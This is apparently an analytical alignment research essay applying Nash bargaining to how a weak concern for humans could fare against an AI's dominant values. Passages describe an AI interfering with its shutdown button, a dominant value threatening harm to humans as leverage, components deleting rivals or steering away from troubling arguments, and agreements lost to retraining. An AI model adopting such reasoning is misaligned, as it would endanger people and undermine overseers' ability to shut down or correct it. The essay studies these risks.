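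Being able to model someone's behaviour as a committee's doesn't prove that their mind contains separate members, or that every small concern has a member representing it. One commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested that some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision, and that a mind looks like a unanimous committee if we ignore the rest. A weak care for humans could easily be among the subagents we ignore.

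If K does have a say, it can veto any policy that would leave it worse off. Starting from a policy that gives K 0.0005 and S 0.9, S could not move to one that gives K 0.0004 and S 0.99, even though S would gain 900 times what K lost. But S can also veto anything that would help humans at the slightest cost to itself.

Wentworth later decided that such a committee would not last. He credits Nate Soares with changing his mind, and he and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, John and David share a pizza, and someone occasionally offers to swap it for another. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, yet their vetoes can leave them stuck with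 mushroom.

So John and David sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents with vetoes have a reason to keep signing such contracts until they act as one agent with one utility function. How they split the benefits is then a bargaining problem.

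K and S could make the same kind of trade. Suppose S has frequent chances to gain 10 units while K loses 1, and K has occasional chances to gain 10 while S loses 1. If both use their vetoes, neither gains anything. If S's chances come up twenty times as often as K's and K gives up its veto completely, K loses 20 units for every 10 it gains. K comes out ahead if it allows a random selection of less than half of S's chances in return for S allowing all of K's. If K's weight is 0.001, Nash's rule sets the fraction at about 49.95%. For each of K's own chances, K then gains about 0.01 units overall and S gains nearly 99.

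On this account, the veto committee describes the disagreement point and the contract is the agreement. K can trade away its veto over the status quo, and at (0.0005, 0.9) it gets about 0.0001 in return. If K could block changes but couldn't keep to a contract, it would have to stay at 0.0005. That isn't much worse for K, but S would lose nearly a tenth of everything it wants, so S would have a strong reason to find a way round K.

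Wentworth and Lorell did not claim a rigorous proof. Their argument assumes that the subagents expect the same offers, and in its simple form they are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on shutting down AI systems, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the essay. He agreed that agents can lose out if they turn down every trade that any of their utility functions ranks below what they have. But he pointed out that there are other rules for acting on incomplete preferences, and that agents who follow them need not lose out.

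Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they prefer one course of events to another only when they run for the same length of time in both. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for a long or a short time. If he is right, incomplete preferences can survive in a capable agent, and a mind's values need not all end up in one utility function. It is less clear whether a weak value could keep a veto that blocked large gains, because the agent would then have much more to gain from removing it.

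### Where the designers put zero

Designers can also create a veto through the numbers they assign to outcomes. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* examines whether bargaining between subagents could make an AI let people switch it off. The essay discusses a suggestion by Wentworth and Lorell for an AI in which one subagent pursues the AI's task, another wants the AI to shut down on request, and each has a veto.

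The AI in the model acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The task subagent's utility depends only on the two actions. The shutdown subagent gets 1 if the AI shuts down after someone presses the button, and 0 if it carries on. Both utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the AI maximises their product. Carrying on after a press makes the product zero, so the AI shuts down as long as doing so gives the task subagent a utility above zero.

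This gives the shutdown subagent an absolute veto, but only because its utility for disobedience is exactly 0. The model multiplies the utilities without first subtracting a fallback from each, which amounts to setting the disagreement point at (0, 0). Suppose the task subagent gets 0.9 if the AI carries on and 0.05 if it shuts down. The products are then 0 for carrying on and 0.05 for shutting down, so the AI shuts down. If the designers had given the shutdown subagent 0.1 for disobedience instead of 0, the products would be 0.09 and 0.05, and the AI would carry on, as the task subagent prefers.

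The veto doesn't depend on weight, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A subagent with a weight of 0.001 could stop the AI as surely as one with a weight of 0.5. Designers could seemingly protect humans in the same way, by giving K a payoff of zero whenever the AI kills people.

This works only if the AI multiplies the payoffs separately in each situation. If the two subagents instead bargain in advance, when there is an even chance that someone will press the button, Nash's rule multiplies their expected payoffs. Say the shutdown subagent has a weight of 0.001 and gets 1 if nobody presses. If the AI always carries on, the shutdown subagent still expects 0.5, and the weighted product is about 0.90. If the AI always obeys, the product is only about 0.48. The low weight matters again because the shutdown subagent's payoff of zero is averaged with its payoff of 1, so it no longer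 makes the product zero.

The essay identifies a different problem, which is that even an AI that always shuts down after a press has a reason to interfere with the button. With the figures above, the product is 0.05 if someone presses the button. If nobody does, the product is 0.9 times whatever payoff the designers give the shutdown subagent in that case. If they set this payoff to 1, the product is 0.9, and the AI would sacrifice some of its task to prevent a press. If they set it to 0.01, the product is 0.009, and the AI has a reason to press the button itself. The AI lacks a reason to interfere only if the two products are equal, which would normally be a coincidence. An absolute veto for K would create a similar problem, because the AI could avoid the veto by staying out of situations where it applied.

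### Stalling, breaking down and walking away

The 0.999 that S gets by acting alone could be either a fallback or an outside option. Vohra and Ray's distinction between the two comes from models of how people haggle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) considered two parties who take turns making offers. In one version, the parties lose from delay because they are impatient. In the other, each refusal might end the negotiations. In both, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree at any given moment becomes very small, provided that the disagreement point is the right one.

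Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain which fallbacks matter when parties bargain. Parties can fail to agree because they keep refusing each other's offers, because some outside event ends the talks, or because one of them leaves. If the main pressure to agree is impatience, the fallbacks are what the parties get while they stall. If it is the risk of a breakdown, the fallbacks are what they would get after one. What a party could get by leaving usually makes no difference. During a strike, for instance, the fallbacks are what the firm and the workers live on while the strike lasts, not what the workers could earn in other jobs.

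In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) complained that economists had often naively used outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their experiment compared this practice with the haggling model, in which an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining. The haggling model predicted the results well. The experiment studied people, and it is unclear how far its findings apply to components of an AI.

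The result also depends on small details of the procedure. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, Shaked found that if a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, the game has several equilibria, and in some of them the threat to leave is believable. They also report that Harsanyi and Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options from a somewhat different model.

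S could leave the bargain only by ending it for good, such as by deleting K or building a successor without it. Suppose this would use up 0.0001 of the resources, and the AI would do nothing useful for either component while they were in deadlock. Deleting K is then an outside option worth 0.9999 to S. With a weight of 0.001, K would have got 0.001, but S would do better by deleting it, so K has to settle for 0.0001. If S could instead get 0.9999 throughout the deadlock, that would be its fallback, and K would get only 0.0000001.

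A deadlock might also end without either component deciding to end it. Whatever keeps S from acting alone could fail at some point, leaving S in control. For this case, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give S's fallback as

λb / (λ + ρ)

where b is S's payoff after a breakdown, λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ is the rate at which S discounts the future. If a breakdown would give S everything, b is 1. When breakdowns are very rare compared with S's impatience, the fallback is close to zero and K gets nearly 0.001, if we hold its weight fixed. When λ is nine times ρ, the fallback is 0.9 and K gets 0.0001. So even in an AI that does nothing during a deadlock, K's share shrinks if S is patient enough to wait for a breakdown that would leave it in control.

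## What a weak value could withhold or threaten

If K has nothing to fall back on, its share is its weight times its leverage, so it needs some way of making S worse off when the two disagree. K could stop contributing to S's projects or damage them. K is withholding something if its refusal only brings S down to what S would get if K did not exist, and it is making a threat if it would push S below that level.

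Withholding can never get K more than its weight, because the most S can lose is everything it wants.

### What S would lose without K

K's most obvious contribution is motivation. An AI that teaches children may work hard at it partly because it cares how they do. Without that motive, S would still have a reason to teach them as long as somebody paid for the lessons, just as a waiter who dislikes people can be polite for the tips. The AI would mostly stop making the effort that nobody checks, and S would lose by that only if customers noticed and went elsewhere. Suppose a tenth of S's output comes from work with people, and this work is 1% less productive without K. Then ε is 0.001, and with a weight of 0.001 K gets a millionth of the resources. If S later stops working with people, K gets nothing.

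K might also know things about people that S needs. K has to predict what people want in order to help them, and S could use the same predictions to sell things or win arguments. But S could have this knowledge without caring about people, just as a con artist can know what people want without caring whether they get it. K could deprive S of the knowledge only if K held the only copy, and even then S could probably relearn most of it from records of human behaviour.

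Finally, K may share machinery with unrelated skills. The parts of a network that keep track of what a person wants might also help it interpret a vague instruction or follow the plot of a story. Removing K could then damage those skills, and S might need a lot of retraining to get them back. However, K would have trouble withholding shared machinery, because S uses it directly rather than through K.

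### Tests that suppress a trait

Researchers can measure this sort of dependence by disabling part of a model and seeing what else gets worse. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for the units in 20 language models that support theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. They gave each model stories that required this ability and similar stories that did not, then zeroed the units whose activity differed most between the two sets, up to 1% of the total. The models got worse at theory of mind and also at pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Both abilities declined more than when the researchers zeroed the same number of unresponsive units.

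Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The result comes mainly from three of the eight ways they tried of choosing the units. They found no clear drop in general language ability, but couldn't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language did. In some further tests, entity tracking (remembering which object is where) declined about as much, so the units may have a more general function than modeling minds. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports a similar effect from altering 0.001% of a model's parameters, a far smaller change. This significantly changed the model's theory of mind and impaired its understanding of language, apparently because those parameters affect how it represents the positions of words.

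These experiments concern knowledge of people, and an AI could keep all of those units without caring about anyone. The nearest tests of care itself concern warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer answers, and their error rates on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the test.

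Warmth in these experiments is a style of answering, which is different from K, just as a brusque surgeon may care a great deal about patients. If warmth and K were the same thing, this result would weaken K's bargaining position, because S would do about as well without it.

Researchers also dispute what caused the errors. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, retrained three models on nearly 16,000 ordinary conversations without changing the tone. On a maths test, a Llama model's score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 and a DeepSeek model's from 0.82 to 0.55. After warm training on the same conversations, the two models scored 0.41 and 0.59. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the conversations and the tests rather than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models are some evidence against this, since they had similar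 retraining and mostly performed as well as before, but there were only two of them. If developers trained the care out of an AI and it got worse at its work, the retraining itself might have caused some of the loss. To measure K's contribution, they would have to compare that AI with one that had equivalent retraining but kept its care.

A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the trait without retraining the model by adding or subtracting the vector while the model runs. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that this steering preserved or slightly improved models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. But the system set the strength of the steering itself, and it hardly steered at all on MMLU, so the result is weak evidence about what a model would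 lose without a trait. A more informative test would subtract a large amount of a trait such as concern for others and then measure the model's performance on work that didn't involve people.

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure dependence rather than strategic refusal, because the researchers disable part of the model from outside and nothing in the model chooses to hold out for better terms. The measured loss is roughly what S would lose if K withdrew everything it contributes, provided that K can withdraw it and S can't find a substitute.

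If S is many components, they may also reach an agreement without K. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies cooperation between distant agents that cannot communicate, and gives an example with three parties. The third has little to offer the other two but would gain a lot from their help. Nash's rule gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the first two could get 5 each by dealing only with each other, which would leave the third with the 3 it can produce alone. A care component that contributes little to anyone else's projects is in a similar position. It would do better if a few other values could achieve a lot more with its help. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* models a related case where every group of parties chooses a joint threat. Its settlement rule is close to the Shapley value, which pays each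 party according to what it adds, on average, to the groups it might join.

### Nash's model of threats

So far K has only refused to help. Nash's original model took the disagreement point as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the parties influence it. Each party first commits to a threat that it will carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain. Because each party can foresee the bargain, it chooses the threat that will get it the best terms, even if it would hate to carry it out. The threats are in equilibrium when neither party could get a better agreement by changing only its own threat.

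Treutlein works through a case in which two parties have equal weights. If each does what is best for itself, both get 3. With that as the disagreement point, Nash's rule would give each of them 4. But one party has an option that would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the other's from 3 to −3. If it threatens to use this option, it gets 4.75 under the agreement and the other party gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 the other party would have had without any negotiation.

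For K and S, the earlier share formula can be rearranged as

x = α + (1 − α)d_K − αd_S.

K wants to make this as large as possible and S wants to make it as small as possible, so choosing threats is a pure contest between them. Suppose K threatens something that would cost K itself c and cost S D. K's share changes by αD − (1 − α)c, so the threat pays only if

D/c > (1 − α)/α.

When α is 0.001, the right-hand side is 999, so K's threat has to hurt S at least 999 times as much as it hurts K. If K could ruin a tenth of S's output, it would gain by threatening to do so only if humans would lose less than about a ten-thousandth of a unit as a result. Even if they would lose nothing, K would gain just 0.0001.

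The same test applies to strikes. K could most easily withhold the work it motivates, such as looking after sick people, but a strike would hurt them as well as S. Unless S lost about a thousand times as much as they did, K would do better to keep working.

S faces the opposite ratio. A threat by S is worthwhile if the harm to K is more than about a thousandth of the loss to S. S could threaten to burn a tenth of the resources to do humans slightly more than a ten-thousandth of a unit of harm and still come out slightly ahead, though the same threat would be absurd against an equally strong opponent.

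Because such threats would set K back so much, K should nearly always use any control it would have during a disagreement to protect people rather than to attack S.

### The hostage problem

S doesn't need to burn a tenth of its resources to threaten K, because harming people usually takes few resources. K is unusually easy to threaten because it cares about people, who are out in the world and can suffer. If S wants to prove theorems, K could threaten to prevent some of the proofs, but K controls little and S heavily discounts its threats.

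Suppose again that α and ε are both 0.001, so that K's share is a millionth. S now commits to doing people some harm h if there is no agreement, at no cost to itself. K's share becomes

αε − (1 − α)h,

which reaches zero when h is about a millionth. In other words, S can cancel everything K gained from its leverage by threatening a harm as bad, by K's own measure, as a gift of a millionth of the resources would be good. Killing or tormenting people would be far worse than that. With a larger h, the formula gives K a negative share. If some agreements would leave people worse off than if the AI had ignored them, K might accept one of those to avoid something worse.

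This result means that even a little kindness in an AI could lead to harm. An indifferent S would have no reason to hurt anyone if K did not exist, but K gives it one because threatening people becomes a way to influence K.

The danger depends on K responding to threats, though. S would gain nothing by threatening a care that is only a reflex, because threats wouldn't change what it does. But a care that meets the four conditions for bargaining also meets most of the conditions for being extorted, so one that could negotiate a share for humans could usually be threatened too.

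Some researchers have suggested surrogate goals as a defence. An agent with a surrogate goal cares as much about losing something worthless as about losing what it really values, so that an extortionist will threaten the worthless thing instead. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists training an AI to have such a goal among the commitments that advanced AIs might learn to make. If K were as upset by the deletion of a certain file as by harm to people, S could threaten the file, and nobody would get hurt if the bargaining failed. K would still concede as much as before, so the defence wouldn't get people a larger share.

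### Who would carry out a threat

Once bargaining has failed, K or S would usually hurt itself and gain nothing by carrying out a threat. Treutlein objects that Nash's model assumes the parties can commit to doing so anyway, which humans often can't, and adds that rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. If S knew that K would refuse, it would have no reason to make the threat.

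A value in a single mind can carry out a threat only through the AI's one body. S probably controls that body most of the time, so it has the means to harm people. K would first have to take control of the body, or at least be able to disrupt what S was doing.

A caring drive also probably wouldn't do the damage it threatened. K isn't opposed to S's projects in themselves. Once the bargain has failed, wrecking them would help nobody and would harm anyone who relies on them, so a drive that acts only for people's sake wouldn't do it. If K is a shard, it would also need to have learned sabotage from past reinforcement, and developers are unlikely to reward that. K could bluff, but S would probably find out, because both rely on the same model of the world, which includes predictions of what the AI will do. If the model predicts that K will relent, S can ignore the threat.

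Repeated dealings make threats easier to believe. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthened the justification for Nash's two-stage model and extended it to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting. An AI's values interact over thousands of decisions, so a component might carry out one threat against its own interests to make the next one believable. But because of the 999-to-1 ratio, more credible threats would mostly help S.

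So K seems unlikely to gain much by threatening S. Whether S would threaten K is less clear. S has the means and the ratio in its favour, but if K's share is only a millionth, S could save at most a millionth by driving that share to zero, which might be too little to justify developing a reputation for hurting people.

### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Another well-known bargaining rule, the CoCo value (short for cooperative-competitive), doesn't protect K either. It applies to parties who can pay each other. They choose whatever produces the largest total payoff and start by splitting it equally. They then imagine a contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, and half the winner's lead is moved from the loser's share to the winner's.

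Hurting the other party is a good way to get ahead in that contest. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor complains about this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, pointing out that if you acquire an option that costs you nothing and that someone would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value lets you demand $500. Everyone therefore gains by inventing nastier weapons, even if nobody ever uses them. With K's weight at 0.001, the matching calculation lets S extract $999 from K with such an option, while K could extract only $1 from S.

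Diffractor traces the problem to an assumption that having more options never hurts. Nash made essentially the same assumption in 1953. It fails in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can start demanding that they take turns swerving.

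The essay proposes a fallback in which each party takes an action it would want to take, given what the other is doing. A threat to hurt people for no benefit would not qualify. (This fallback is a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties may coordinate their actions using a shared random signal.) The parties then split the surplus over the fallback. In a disagreement between K and S, S would use the resources for its own ends and K would do what little it could for humans. If that gave humans nothing, K's share would return to αε.

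Diffractor admits that there are usually many such fallbacks with no obvious way to choose among them, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties. One commenter argued that the threat is less unreal than Diffractor suggests, because an agent that can choose any policy could sensibly decide to drive straight ahead whenever bargaining breaks down, if having that policy gets it better results. The commenter also pointed out that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before the bargain, to move the fallback in their favour.

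Treutlein suggests that a later proposal by Diffractor, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, may resist threats better. One party goes first and takes as much as it can while leaving the other no worse off than if the other had simply looked after itself. The calculation is then repeated with the order reversed, and each party gets the average of its two results. Diffractor proved that giving each party a button that destroys the other's payoff without reducing its own doesn't change this average.

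The proposal has each party go first half the time. If K instead goes first with probability α, and if its fallback is zero and payoffs are linear, K gets ε when it goes first and nothing when S does. Its average payoff is then αε, which no longer depends on S's ability to hurt people.

The protection is incomplete, because some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, which the parties would have to bargain over, and because conditional threats can still work. S might commit to an action that goes badly for K unless K gives in. How much S can gain this way depends on what K giving in is worth to S, not on how horrible the threat is, but S could use such a threat to take away a fallback that K would otherwise have kept.

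More importantly, nothing obliges the values in an AI to follow any of these rules. K could adopt its own policy of ignoring threats, but if S carried them out, K would have to hold firm while S harmed people. Even perfect resistance to threats would only bring K back to αε. It would stop S from taking K's share by force, but the share would still be small because S hardly needs K.

### When the mind learns to do without K

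S may also need K less over time. In the example of an AI that works with people, ε was 0.001 and K's share was a millionth. As the AI improves, its general knowledge may cover whatever K used to contribute, and ε might fall to 0.00000001. If α is still 0.001, K's share is then one part in a hundred billion, which is 100,000 times smaller than before, even though the AI cares about humans just as much.

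This could happen without S planning it. If the components always reach agreement, S gains only K's share by replacing K completely, so it would spend at most a millionth of the resources to get that share. Ordinary learning is the more likely cause, because an AI that gets better at predicting people for any reason depends less on whatever K knows about them.

K may gain little from an early, binding deal if S can foresee what is coming, though K would seem to have good reason to seek one. Suppose the AI produces 1 unit while ε is 0.001 and a million units after ε has fallen to 0.00000001. S would lose 0.001 units by disagreeing in the first period and 0.01 in the second, and K gets a thousandth of what S would lose. If they bargain separately in each period, K gets 0.000001 units and then 0.00001, or 0.000011 in total. If they bargain once at the start over both periods, S would lose 0.011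 units by disagreeing throughout, so K again gets 0.000011. The early deal gives K no more because S bases what it concedes for the later period on how little it will need K then.

K gains much more from an early bargain if an early disagreement would do lasting damage. Suppose that without K's cooperation at the start, the AI would grow more slowly and all its later output would be 0.1% smaller. S would then lose about 1,000 units if they disagreed, and K would get about 1 unit from a bargain, roughly 90,000 times as much as before. So K's best opportunity to bargain is when S needs its help with something that all later output depends on. K would also do well if S thought it would need K for longer than it really would, or if S cared little about the distant future.

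The deal then has to last, even though K will have almost nothing to withhold by the time S is supposed to deliver. People solve this problem with courts. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs bargaining with each other might have ways to commit that humans lack, such as changing their own values or handing decisions to a successor built to honour the terms. The two components of a mind could in principle use either method. If S came to value giving humans their agreed share for its own sake, it would deliver even after K had lost its leverage. A successor could have the share written into its goals from the start.

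The small size of K's share helps K. Once S can do without K, breaking a deal that gives K a millionth would gain S only about a millionth, so a safeguard would be enough if S would lose slightly more than that by getting around it. But a small share is also easy to lose by accident. Developers who retrain the AI for another purpose could erase the agreement without anybody noticing, and an AI designing its successor might drop the term as negligible.

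Being able to commit also creates a contest over who commits first. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice follows a program that demands the whole resource if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. S could treat K the same way. If K's fallback is zero, it prefers almost any offer to a breakdown, and S can probably verify this by consulting the model they share. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent in Bob's position might refuse to learn about such commitments until it could make its own, so that nobody could influence it by committing early. K can hardly avoid learning about S's commitments while it relies on the same source of information as S.

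Timing may be K's greatest difficulty. K must meet the conditions for being a bargainer before it can strike a binding deal, and that probably takes a fairly sophisticated mind. A mind that sophisticated may already have learned most of what K could have offered it. If ε falls before K can bargain, K will no longer have anything to offer.

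## What sets the bargaining weights: patience, credence, training or reasons

Even with full leverage, K gets no more than its weight plus whatever it has to fall back on, and most of the examples so far have assumed a weight of 0.001. Nash's rule is scale-invariant, meaning it ignores how intensely anyone cares, so the weight isn't just how much the AI cares about humans. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, count this as an advantage, because a moral theory that you hardly believe can't dominate your decisions just because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. It also means that making K more intense would not get humans anything extra.

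The weight must come from something else, possibly how long each component can wait, how confident the AI is that human welfare matters, or how much training has reinforced the care.

### Who can afford to wait

Economists usually start with patience. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one, but both lose from delay. So each player should accept any offer worth at least as much as waiting a round and making their own.

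Let δ_K and δ_S be the fractions of a payoff's value that remain for K and S after one round's delay. Suppose K gets a when it makes the offer and b when S does. S offers K just enough to make waiting pointless, so b = δ_K a. K does the same for S, so 1 − a = δ_S(1 − b). Solving the two equations gives

a = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_K δ_S).

As the rounds get shorter, it stops mattering who goes first, and K's share approaches

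r_S / (r_K + r_S),

where r_K and r_S are the rates at which K and S discount the future. Binmore and colleagues point out that this is a weighted Nash solution in which each party's weight is proportional to one divided by its discount rate.

K is probably the less patient component, because it cares about people who are alive now, and they age, fall ill and die while the components bargain. If S wants to prove theorems or settle distant galaxies, it can wait. With discount rates of r_K = 0.1 and r_S = 0.0001 per year, K's weight is 0.0001/0.1001, or about 0.001. If the two exchanged one offer a year, K's share would be 0.00105 if it made the first offer and 0.00095 if S did.

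A discount rate of 0.1 may be too high for K, since somewhat under 1% of people die each year. If those deaths were K's only reason to hurry, r_K and K's weight would both be about 0.01. If people no longer aged or fell ill, K could wait almost as long as S, and its weight would be close to a half. These weights don't depend on how large a part of the AI's mind K is.

An AI's values might settle their differences in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to die in the meantime. This speed wouldn't help K in Rubinstein's model, because K's share depends on the ratio of the two discount rates, not on how long the bargaining takes. But when delay does so little harm, other pressures to agree may matter more, such as the risk that bargaining will break down for good. In Binmore and colleagues' model, each party's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + r), where λ is the rate of breakdown and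 r is the party's discount rate, so a high risk of breakdown evens out the weights. With λ = 1 per year, K's weight rises from 0.001 to about 0.48.

That would be excellent for K if a breakdown left both components with nothing. If it left S in control, though, the same risk would raise S's fallback to λ/(λ + r_S). Multiplying K's new weight by its new leverage gives a share of

r_S / (2λ + r_K + r_S).

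With λ = 1, this is about 0.00005. K's weight has grown to nearly half, but its share has fallen to a twentieth of what it was.

The patience formula also assumes that each round of delay reduces what a party will get by a fixed percentage. Rubinstein considered players who instead lose a fixed amount per round, and found that the one who loses less gets nearly everything. Suppose K loses 0.002 per round and S loses 0.001. K gets 0.001 if it makes the first offer and nothing if S does. With percentage losses in the same ratio, K would get about a third. Fixed losses may describe K's position fairly well, because an idle hospital loses about as many patients each day however generous the eventual agreement is.

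If S is made up of several values, patience may not determine K's share at all. Binmore and colleagues report an example by Shaked in which three players take turns making proposals and all three must agree. As long as a payoff keeps at least half its value from one round to the next, any division of the pie can be an equilibrium. The division becomes unique if the players ignore everything that happened earlier in the bargaining. Equally patient players who hardly discount the future then get nearly equal shares.

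The bargaining weights also depend on who can make offers. Binmore and colleagues leave aside models in which one party makes all the offers, because that party then has all the bargaining power. A mind could easily work that way, with S proposing the plans and K able only to approve or block them. K's weight would then be zero, and it would get only its fallback, however patient it was.

Even when patience determines the division, the bargaining weights depend partly on how we describe the parties' preferences. Binmore and colleagues note that we can represent the same preferences about timing with different discount rates if we also change the payoffs. For example, if we write K's payoff as x^0.001 instead of x, K's discount rate becomes 0.0001, the same as S's. Nash's rule with equal weights then gives K the same thousandth of the resources. So the same K could be described as a party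 with low weight and linear payoffs, or as one with equal weight that gains very little from resources beyond a very small amount.

People don't bargain quite as the model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* studied players with unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome. The players tended to refuse lopsided offers. An offer of a thousandth is extremely lopsided, but there is no obvious reason for a value inside an AI to refuse it on principle.

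### Confidence that human welfare matters

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt chose credences as the weights of moral theories because unequal credences "must make a difference" to what a person does.

Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) describes a less technical version. You imagine dividing yourself into sub-agents, each fully committed to one moral theory, and give each a share of your money and time in proportion to your confidence in its theory. The sub-agents can then spend their shares separately or make deals. If you are 10% confident in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large part of what they have, Plant thinks you would end up giving roughly 10% of your resources to charity.

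Kaczmarek and colleagues developed this into Moral Marketplace Theory, in which credence determines the share of resources each theory owns, and therefore what it gets without an agreement. The theories then bargain with equal weights. If the AI's credence in a theory that favours humans is 0.001, that theory starts with a thousandth of the resources and can keep them even if it has nothing to trade.

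In one example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. She would give her money to a fertility charity under the first theory and to a contraception charity under the second, and the two donations would cancel out. On each theory, a pound is worth 10 if it goes to the favoured charity, −10 if it goes to the rival charity, and 3 if it goes to malaria nets. Under Nash's rule, all the money goes to nets.

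Suppose instead that Jane's credences give the first theory £1,000 and the second £1. The second can offer to spend its pound on nets instead of contraception, so that it would lose 7 units of value and the first would gain 13. In return, the first would move some money from fertility to nets. With equal bargaining weights, it moves £1.20, and the second theory has a net gain of about 8.6. If credence also set the weights, the first theory would move only 54p, and the second's net gain would be less than 0.02.

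Kaczmarek and colleagues say in a note that they use equal weights where Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use unequal ones, and call the difference unimportant for their purposes. But it matters a great deal for a component as weak as K. If K had only a thousandth of the resources to trade with, equal weights would still give it half of the gains.

One commenter on Plant's essay objected that proportional shares should be derived from the theory, not assumed. Plant replied that it seems natural to give 80% of your resources to a theory in which you are 80% confident, and less natural to give it 80% of the "bargaining power". This reply appeals to intuition and doesn't derive the shares, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weights have the same problem. A theory's weight could depend on credence without being proportional to it. For instance, if weights were proportional to the square of credence,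 a theory with a credence of 0.001 and a single rival would have a weight of about one millionth.

The earlier result about identical copies is a better defence of proportional weights. If weights were squared credences, splitting a theory into two equal halves would halve its combined weight. The result rules out many other formulas, but it doesn't show why an AI should divide resources by bargaining at all.

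If K's weight is a credence, evidence can change it. An AI that thought there was a 0.1% chance that human welfare mattered for its own sake might come across an argument that raised this to 1%, which would increase K's weight tenfold. Another argument might reduce the weight to almost nothing.

The components might try to control which arguments the AI considers. Plant describes someone who is 40% confident in one theory and 60% in another, and who suspects that studying philosophy would change this to 50% each. The second theory's sub-agent would lose resources, so it would resist the study. The numbers are slightly odd, because someone who expected to end up at 50% should already be at 50%. But a component that noticed a troubling argument before the rest of the mind might well have a reason to steer the AI's attention away from it.

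Credence can set K's weight only if the AI's care for humans depends on a belief about what matters. Someone who is fond of cats doesn't usually assign a probability to the claim that fondness for cats is correct. If an AI cares about humans in the same way, it has no credence to use as K's weight.

### What training reinforces

K's weight might instead come from how often training rewarded it. If so, this would be a reason to doubt that an AI's eventual division of resources says much about what is worth doing. The argument has four steps:

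1. Reinforcement determines how strongly a value bids for control of the AI's behaviour.
2. The strength of its bids determines how much a value counts when the AI reflects on what it wants.
3. So a value's share after reflection is a record of how often training rewarded it.
4. How often training rewarded a value is not evidence of its merit, so the share isn't either.

The first step is roughly what shard theory claims, and the process can be crude. The Alignment Forum's overview of the theory considers a rule that would reinforce everything that became active in the last 30 seconds, including irrelevant twitches. Under such a rule, a care for humans could gain strength just by being active while the AI did something else that earned a reward.

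But a computation can run often and still lose when it conflicts with another. Someone may say good morning to the neighbours every day and still walk straight past them when late for a train. To infer from frequent reinforcement that the care for humans has a large bargaining weight, we would need to know what happened when it conflicted with something else during training.

The second step is more doubtful. Soares gives the example of people who really enjoy attacking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it. We can't tell from the strength of the two feelings which would survive if these people thought it over. They might decide that they had been cruel and stop, or that the unease was silly and carry on.

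Values that only become active in certain situations raise a similar problem. Soares suggests that people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but might still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they could conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or that they needn't care so much about the ones they can. An AI whose care for humans had developed in conversations with individual users could likewise extend that care to people it never talks to, or come to care less about its users. K's weight might rise or fall a lot during reflection without any further training.

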